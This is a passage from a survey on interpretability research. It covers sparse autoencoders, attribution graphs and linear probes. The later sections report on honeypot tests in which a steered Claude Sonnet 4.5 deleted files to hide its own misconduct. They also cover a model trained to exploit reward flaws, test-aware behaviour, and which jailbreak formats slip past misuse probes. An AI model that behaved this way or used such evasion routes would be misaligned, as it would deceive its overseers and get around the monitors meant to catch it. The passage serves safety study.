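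CLTs may be especially prone to this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the result of a one-week research sprint, tested them on a toy network whose mechanism was known in advance. The CLT turned computations with several steps into sums of one-step computations. The sparsity penalty favours this. If a network computes B from A and then C from B, a faithful account needs one latent for each step, but a single cross-layer latent that detects A can write both B and C. The evidence from real language models is preliminary and consists of cases where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour.

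Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this. Its shorter paths are easier to read and raise the replacement score, but they might also be wrong about the order of events.

### Which claims an error term allows

An attribution graph can support the claim that a pathway contributes to an answer. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the real model and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Because this experiment used the whole model, including everything the CLT had failed to capture, it shows that the state latents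 affect the answer, even if the graph's error nodes also contribute.

The claim that no other pathway exists is much harder to support. In the Dallas case it is false, since the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Even if the graph had shown no shortcut, that would have been weak evidence that none existed. The graph could have missed a shortcut that ran through an error node, determined where a head attended, or kept a latent switched off, since these graphs include only active latents by default. Ablation can't rule out other pathways either, because self-repair can hide the effect of removing an important component.

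An important pathway may remain unknown even when an explanation scores highly. Suppose latents contribute 9.0 to the logit of the model's answer and error nodes contribute 1.0, so latents account for 90%. If the answer beats its nearest rival by only 0.5, then without the error nodes' contribution the model would have chosen the rival.

Claims about contribution also need care. Anthropic's method of intervening holds part of the network fixed, so some of the predicted changes in later latents will appear whether or not the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. Labels can also mislead, even when they seem plausible, so they need to be tested by intervention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass, and both seem to mean "green". Suppressing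 one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing. The second turned out to be about the numerical codes for colours, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

Evidence that a pathway is absent usually has to come from outside the graph. Marks and colleagues couldn't rule out that their edited classifier's error nodes still held information about gender. But they showed that its answers hardly varied with gender any more on balanced data, which was what they wanted to know. That test works when researchers know what to look for and have data that would reveal it. It would not help much with the scrambled malware request, where researchers didn't know which part of the input had triggered the refusal and almost all the relevant nodes were error nodes.

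## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods, and the 2025 decision to deprioritise them

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers had mostly judged SAEs by indirect measures such as reconstruction error and sparsity. But a small reconstruction error doesn't prove that an SAE's latents are useful. In early 2025, several groups tested SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting a concept in a prompt or pushing a model's output towards it. The SAEs mostly performed worse than simpler baseline methods, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised research on them.

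### The case for classifying with a few latents

Most of these tests used probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen concept. A dense linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation $\mathbf{x}$. A sparse SAE probe gives weights only to a small set $S$ of latents, with activations $f_i$:

$$s_{\text{dense}} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i + b$$

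A dense probe should outperform a sparse one on data like the training data, because it can compute most of what the sparse probe can and can also use information in the SAE's error term.

Researchers hoped that probes trained on SAE latents would outperform dense probes on unfamiliar data. Suppose that all the harmful prompts in a training set are commands, while many of the harmless ones are questions. A dense probe can reduce its training error by treating a question mark as a sign of harmlessness, but it will then miss harmful questions. A probe limited to a few latents is less able to rely on such spurious cues, and it needs only one latent if that latent represents harmful intent. A person can also read the labels of the chosen latents and remove any that look irrelevant.

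The argument assumes that the concept is simple when expressed in latents and that a probe with few latents to choose from will select the right ones.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the argument on Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with 9 billion weights. Their probes had to detect harmful user requests, including those inside jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

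For training, the team took harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. They wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, including role-play scripts and a string of characters designed to break the model's safeguards. They also wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contains. The out-of-distribution test set drew on other collections and used wrappers that the probes had not seen in training, including two new jailbreaks and requests to repeat a text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts.

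The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

The SAE probes did worse than the dense probe. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes that used between 5 and 20 latents did fit it and handled new prompts of the familiar kind. But they lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the dense probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

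The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. After the larger drop, a probe misranks about one pair in twenty, compared with one in a thousand for a probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

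The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for the Gemma 2 models. One possible explanation for the gap between them and the dense probe was that they had been trained on web-style data formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. So the team trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch, and separately fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both helped, but they closed only about half the gap. Resetting some latents so that they could learn new concepts made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data. Two ways of choosing the latents for the sparse probes gave similar results.

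The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect, because the dense probe was trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean. When the team looked for latents that separated the two training collections, one of the best was a question-mark detector, which worked because only Alpaca contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Without the SAEs' help, the dense probe might have generalised less well.

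Smith and colleagues had several explanations for the failure and suspected that more than one was right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Spurious cues may also have latents as neat as those for the real signal, in which case sparsity would not make a probe more likely to use the real signal. This last possibility would undermine the original argument however good the SAE was. In hindsight, the team said they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

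### What the team stopped doing

In the post announcing these results, the team said it was deprioritising "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, at least for the time being. It still planned to use SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring mysterious model behaviour. It wanted the field to spend less effort on finding slightly better trade-offs between sparsity and reconstruction error, and more on the flaws that hold SAEs back in practical tasks. The team planned to work next on model diffing (comparing the internals of two related models), models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

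Smith and colleagues stressed that the harmful-intent experiment alone would not have justified deprioritising sparse autoencoders. Other groups had reported negative results on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The known successes, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), tended to involve simple or contrived concepts. Researchers had also found defects in the latents themselves. In feature absorption, for example, a latent can fail to activate on some clear instances of its apparent concept because a more specific latent activates on them instead.

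The team reasoned that a single failure means little, since the task might be a bad fit, but that it should be easier to find uses for a real breakthrough in interpretability. It also thought related methods such as transcoders were unlikely to transform the field soon. The attribution graphs described in the previous section rely on transcoders, so this forecast applied to work that Anthropic was expanding at the time.

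The team also concluded that linear probes work remarkably well, and suggested that developers could already use them to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

### One hundred and thirteen classification tasks

A single task could be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Two of them also worked on the DeepMind post, so this broader test is not fully independent of it.

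With so many tasks and SAEs, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some task by luck. To guard against this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method scores best on validation data and only then looks at its test score. They did this with five standard methods, then again with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test score.

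The procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. This was no longer the case when the researchers corrupted labels or changed the type of prompt, so in those tests they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with slightly lower average performance |
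| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Changed prompts | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered prompts | Often worse than logistic regression |

The researchers expected SAEs to tie with simpler methods at best when data was plentiful, because any method can then learn the concept. They expected the other conditions to favour SAEs. An earlier, less thorough round of the work had looked better for SAEs, and the companion post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the final results "substantially more negative".

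One failure could be traced to a latent that did not generalise from English to French. The task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 languages, the latent was most active on English and not active at all on French. Its label, which mentioned living rooms, was accurate for the texts it was based on but suggested a more general concept than the latent detected.

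They also tested whether spurious latents caused the drop in performance. For three of the tasks with changed prompts, a language model ranked the latents by relevance, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. This improved performance slightly on two of the tasks, but the gain was far smaller than what the SAE probes had lost when the prompts changed. The main problem seems to have been latents like the "living room" one, which were relevant but too narrow.

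This paper also shows how a weak baseline can mislead. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest activation on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the dense probes still used only the last token. After they added a dense probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

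Newer SAE designs did not help much either. Probing performance rose slightly across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers did not judge SAEs in general by these results. They pointed out that probing is a proxy for usefulness, and that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

### AxBench and the trouble with labels

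Steering means changing a model's activations as it generates text in order to change the output. The simplest way to steer with an SAE is to increase the activation of one latent. Using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other steering methods and measured how well each approach detects concepts.

At detecting concepts, SAE latents averaged an AUROC of about 0.70. The best method, which is very simple, averaged about 0.94. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the resulting direction.

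For steering, a language model judged each response on whether it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). Each received 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score was their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

A response with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but any zero makes the whole score zero. This scoring penalises steering that is too strong, because a model that can only talk about baseball no longer answers the question. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9 out of 2. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, averaged about 0.6, and SAEs scored below 0.2.

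Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. The gap between SAEs and fine-tuning is more informative, but part of it may come from how the latents were labelled. AxBench used Neuronpedia's labels, which a language model wrote from texts that activate each latent. A latent that activates on texts about baseball won't necessarily make the model write about baseball.

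Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, looked for better labels. They searched for latents whose activity matched the topic tags that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They dropped latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one for all. On Gemma 2 9B, the SAE scores for several forums came close to the LoRA score in AxBench, although prompting still did better.

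These latents scored almost as well as prompting for including the concept, which suggests that much of the remaining difference came from less fluent or less relevant responses. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model. The selection procedure kept only topics for which the SAE had a well-matched latent, but someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular topic can't swap it for an easier one. The result is therefore good evidence that AxBench underrated the best latents, but weaker evidence that an SAE will have a suitable latent when someone needs one.

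Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked whether readable latents also steer well. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each SAE's interpretability by how accurately a language model could use descriptions of its latents to predict when those latents are active. SAEs with higher interpretability scores tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the two measures order about 65% of pairs of SAEs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance.

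The researchers then selected latents by how much turning them up changed the model's next-token predictions. This improved steering scores by 52.52% on average over the best previous selection method. Among the selected latents, interpretability no longer correlated with steering scores, which means that having a readable label and having a strong effect on the output are separate properties.

### Using SAEs to find concepts nobody had named

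In all of these tests, the researchers chose the concept first. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results are confined to work of this kind. Other work aims to discover the concepts. For example, an auditor may want to know which properties of a text bias a model's decisions, or a medical researcher which properties of a patient's notes predict an outcome, without having a list to start from. A probe can't help until someone has thought of the concept and labelled examples of it, whereas an SAE offers thousands of candidates without labelling.

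The question-mark latent at Google DeepMind is an example, since nobody had set out to look for question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found two more. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and by that measure 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. In another dataset, which mixed human and AI writing, a useful latent responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

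However, simpler methods could have led to both discoveries. The sentences on which a plain linear classifier disagreed with CoLA's labels were also mostly ungrammatical. When the researchers ran their linear classifier for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* still recommends SAEs for this kind of search because sites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels and examples.

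In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a more demanding test, an auditing game in which investigators try to discover a hidden objective that others have deliberately trained into a model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the automated ratings that developers use in training. Four teams investigated without knowing this, and three found the objective. The techniques that helped included using SAEs, studying the training data and trying to provoke the model into revealing its behaviour.

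This showed SAEs contributing to something close to a real safety investigation. But in the discussion under the DeepMind post, Sam Marks listed the game among the cases where a simpler method had since proved strong. In this case the method was semantic search, which retrieves documents by meaning rather than exact words. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. However, semantic search only helps people who have the training data, and outside auditors often don't.

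Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a classifier that detects personal information, such as names and addresses, for the Japanese company Rakuten. The developers trained it on synthetic data and then used it on real customer data. SAE probes generalised to the real data much better than other probes, as expected from the original argument. But the concept was known in advance, so the task falls outside the position paper's rule for when to use SAEs.

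Goodfire sells interpretability services, and this is its own account of a single project, so it is weaker evidence than the results from 113 tasks. But it suggests the outcome depends on how the training and test data differ. Goodfire also reports that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than having a language model check each text, with similar accuracy. Most of that saving probably comes from using a probe of any kind, since dense probes are cheap too.

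### Poor dictionaries, easy tasks or a limited need for interpretability

The negative results could mean that SAEs are poor at finding a model's concepts. The strongest evidence for this is that dense probes succeeded on the same activations. A single direction could capture the information about harmful intent, but no latent isolated it. The "living room" latent and the information lost in reconstruction also support this interpretation. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers behind it said he would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the probes, but that the size of the gap counted against them.

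Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. He had never seen much reason to expect that they would. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, he argued, its sparse probes might still generalise no better than dense ones. He thought a fairer test would be to have a person read the latents and exclude the irrelevant ones, as his team had done with the classifier that confused gender with profession.

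Another commenter raised the related problem that the model may use a concept that differs slightly from the one in the dataset's labels. An SAE that found the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the labels, even though the SAE described the model more accurately. The commenter suggested testing how well SAEs predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read.

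The tasks may also have been too easy to reveal an advantage. A baseline that scores 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, and researchers can collect thousands of labelled examples of harmful intent. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where such data are hard to get. As an example, he contrasted a model that says what it believes with one that says what it thinks the human believes. If the two always give the same answers in the available data, no probe trained on those data can learn to tell them apart, but someone looking inside the model might. Another participant doubted that this would happen often, because people could put the same effort into creating better data.

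Marks's best example, the gender and profession task, has become less convincing because someone showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that the sparse autoencoder method would work on a harder one. He still thought the general argument held, because few other methods can remove an unwanted cue without labelled examples of it.

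The broadest reading is that interpretability helps less often than its supporters had hoped, whatever tool they use. Marks argued that a probe used purely as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody examines the direction it finds. When such a probe beats an SAE, the task may not have required understanding the model. The same applies to prompting in AxBench and semantic search in the auditing game. On this view, Google DeepMind should have become more doubtful about interpretability in general, not just SAEs. One participant in the discussion partly agreed, but thought that as models improve, it might become harder to explain their behaviour without examining their internals.

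These readings are compatible, and the evidence for them comes from different tests. The results on detecting known concepts count against current SAEs, because a better direction was available in the same activations, but they provide little evidence about what a perfect dictionary would do. The poor steering scores came partly from bad labels and badly chosen latents, which later work has improved. SAEs did help with discovery, but simple methods later matched them there, which is mostly evidence for the broadest reading.

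### SAEs after the decision

Google DeepMind continued to produce SAEs. In December 2025, the same month it set out its wider strategy, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. The release is consistent with the March decision, which kept SAEs as a tool, and it gives outside researchers dictionaries that most could not afford to train themselves.

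Other researchers compared SAEs with baselines in which part of the system is random. In "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that had random weights and no training. The latents scored about as well for interpretability as latents from trained models. One plausible reason is that even a random network represents different words differently, so a latent can respond to a particular word and get a clear label even though the model has learned nothing.

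*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with baselines that kept either the latents' directions or their activation patterns random. The baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs on measures of interpretability, probing and editing. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. These results don't undermine findings that rest on interventions in a trained model, such as replacing Texas latents with California ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

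Anthropic has continued to use SAEs in safety work. In its June 2026 research notes, it describes how researchers find a transcript where a model behaves worryingly and check which latents are active. Some of these indicate a broader tendency, such as distress or awareness of being under evaluation. The researchers can then use those latents as probes on other transcripts or trace them in attribution graphs. The same latent can thus be used both to discover a concept and to detect it.

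The notes also report that an SAE can produce thousands of latent activations for even a short transcript, because it processes one token at a time, and that many of the latents concern grammar or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme therefore averaged the activations over each turn of the conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. If 50 latents are active for each input, a 500-token turn gives 25,000 latent activations with an ordinary SAE and 50 with this one.

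They tried both versions on Qwen 2.5 7B. In one conversation, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The most active ordinary latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But the turn-averaged latents were worse for telling one turn from nine others, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because ordinary latents often pick up the exact words in a turn. Both tests compare one SAE with another, so they don't show whether either is more useful than having a language model read the transcript.

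## Probes and steering vectors for concepts chosen in advance

Most of the simple methods that outperformed SAEs in the 2025 tests work from the top down. The researcher first chooses a concept, such as harmful intent, and then looks for it in the model's activations without dividing the model into parts. These methods don't explain how the model computes anything, but they need little enough computation to run on every request that a commercial model receives. Anthropic has also used them to investigate why a new model had stopped failing its safety tests.

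### From contrasting examples to a direction

The researcher collects texts that show the concept and similar texts that don't, runs the model on both sets, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. Ideally the two sets differ only in the concept, because the direction computed from these activations will also reflect any other consistent difference.

The simplest direction is the difference in means, the method that detected concepts best in AxBench. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_+$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_-$ are the average activations with and without the concept, it is

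$$\mathbf{d} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-$$

Logistic regression instead looks for the direction that best separates the individual examples. It turns a linear probe's score into a probability that the concept is present:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the concept and 0 if it doesn't:

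$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right]$$

Either direction can serve as a probe, which compares $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ or $\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ with a threshold. Either can also serve as a steering vector, with a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the concept and a negative one to suppress it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \mathbf{d}$$

Difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions even in two dimensions. Suppose two texts with the concept have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two texts without it have (1, 1) and (3, 3). The means are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference in means is (2, 0). A probe in this direction uses only the first number, so it gives (3, 1) and (3, 3) the same score even though only (3, 1) comes from a text with the concept. Logistic regression gives a direction proportional to (1,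 −1), which separates the two groups perfectly because subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for both texts with the concept and 0 for both texts without it.

The second number averages 2 in both groups, so it can't be used on its own to detect the concept. Logistic regression still uses it because the two numbers rise and fall together within each group, and subtracting one from the other cancels that variation. The subtraction helps with detection but not with steering. Adding (2, 0) to the activations without the concept gives (3, 1) and (5, 3), the activations with the concept. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (2, 0) and (4, 2). The logistic probe scores these just as highly, but they match neither of the activations with the concept.

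Linear probes date from 2016, when Alain and Bengio used them to find out what information each layer of a network contains. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces how the idea grew into a research programme of its own. *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) proposed a top-down approach to making AI transparent and identified directions for broad properties such as honesty and harmlessness. Turner and colleagues showed that adding a vector made from contrasting prompts could control a model's output without further training. In 2023 these methods were an alternative to reverse-engineering networks. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was advising interpretability researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate.

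### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped failing its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan may uncover its own past misconduct, and that nobody will log deletions during an upcoming maintenance window. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 took none. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80% of its responses that the situation looked like a test.

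The researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not recognise the tests. They made four vectors from pairs of prompts. For one vector, they subtracted the model's activation on the last token of "The following is a real scenario" from its activation on the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario". Steering against this vector at every token should push the model towards treating the scenario as real. They also tried ten SAE latents with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content".

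Steering against any of the fourteen vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some vectors also led to misaligned actions. The highest rate was 8–9% of scenarios, and most vectors had rates between 0% and 5%. In the maintenance-window scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete anything, while the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files. The unsteered model had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognising a test can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

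Steering had less effect in other tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and its rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero under steering. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it behaved worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concluded that the improvement during training came partly from recognising tests and partly from better behaviour.

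Google DeepMind's summary of the case describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. This is a stronger claim than the system card makes. The card says strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

### Ruling out side effects of the vector

A steering vector could cause misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness. The simplest is that any large enough change to the model's activations might do so. To test this, Anthropic steered with ten randomly chosen SAE latents, scaled to the same size as the selected ones. The random latents reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. This control is weaker evidence about the prompt-pair vectors, because Anthropic did not scale them to that size. That limitation matters because, according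 to Google DeepMind, the most effective vector came from a pair of prompts.

Steering can also damage a model's reasoning while its text still reads normally. Anthropic's researchers discarded garbled transcripts, but in the maintenance-window case the steered model deleted the files without its usual deliberation, and they could not rule out that its reasoning had got worse. A suitable control would be to run the steered model on ordinary reasoning problems at the same steering strength. The researchers tuned the strengths ad hoc and called for more systematic ways to measure such damage.

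It is harder to rule out that a vector combines two concepts. If the evaluation-awareness vector also contains something like ethical caution, subtracting it would make a model behave worse even if the model had never suspected a test. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here. The prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, and steering did not make the model misbehave in the financial-crimes test, where it rarely mentioned testing. Both are weak evidence against a combined vector. A direct check would be to subtract the vector in situations that the model takes to be real and see whether its behaviour still gets worse.

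Researchers can also check steering against a known answer by training the model themselves. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation. If researchers know how such a model behaves when it detects no signs of a test, they can see whether steering reproduces that behaviour or produces something new.

Anthropic also tested, without steering, whether four of the SAE latents predicted which of 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention testing, the latents predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. They therefore explain little of the natural variation in behaviour, though they may still have contributed to the change over training.

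The experiment is good evidence that the score of zero overstated how well the model behaves, but it gives a poor estimate of the true rate. Eight out of 100 is statistically compatible with a rate from about 4% to 15%, and it was the highest result of fourteen attempts.

### Probes that check every request

The main practical use of probes so far is detecting requests that a model should not help with. Probes need far less computation than having another language model read each conversation, because they reuse activations that the model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

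The difficulty is that harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Refusing every flagged request would turn away about 111 legitimate users for each harmful one. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare harmful requests are.

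The usual remedy is a cascade, in which the probe only selects requests for a second classifier that uses more compute. If the second classifier also caught 90% and wrongly flagged 1%, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, 81 correct alerts and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice, two classifiers tend to share some mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that a probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate language model classifier than the scores of two language model classifiers did with each other. Pairing a language model classifier with a probe may therefore work better than pairing it with a second language model, even where the probe is no more accurate.

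Their probe has to judge a response while the model is still writing it, although the training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. So the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens, giving $\bar{z}_t$ at token $t$, and weighted each token's loss by

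$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens that the probe considers harmless then count for little, and a confident false alarm counts for a lot.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the cascade on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. The cascade was meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a language model classifier on every exchange. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight target questions. These results don't show what share of harmful requests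 in real traffic the system catches, because nobody knows how many there were.

### When requests differ from the training data

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in unfamiliar kinds of input. They compared a standard linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with a more elaborate design of their own and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

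| Test set | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | Missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
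| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. If 90 tokens of an attack score +10 each and the other 899,910 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest token score instead avoids this, but a long prompt has many tokens that could score high by chance. One probe of that kind missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and then takes the highest window average.

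Training on long prompts also worked, with a similar overall error, but was 22 times as expensive. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. It is no longer linear, because it first passes each activation through a small neural network. Google DeepMind's March 2025 remark that linear probes work remarkably well therefore needs some qualification for this use.

Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which the probe defers to Gemini 2.5 Flash on some requests. When it deferred on about 8% of them, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. The last row of the table shows that an attacker who adapts to the defence can still often get past both the probe and Flash, and the researchers say their techniques do little to prevent this.

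### Deception probes lack reliable labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the clearly labelled examples they would need to test a detector for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Experts can label a request for help with a cyberattack by reading it, but deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve.

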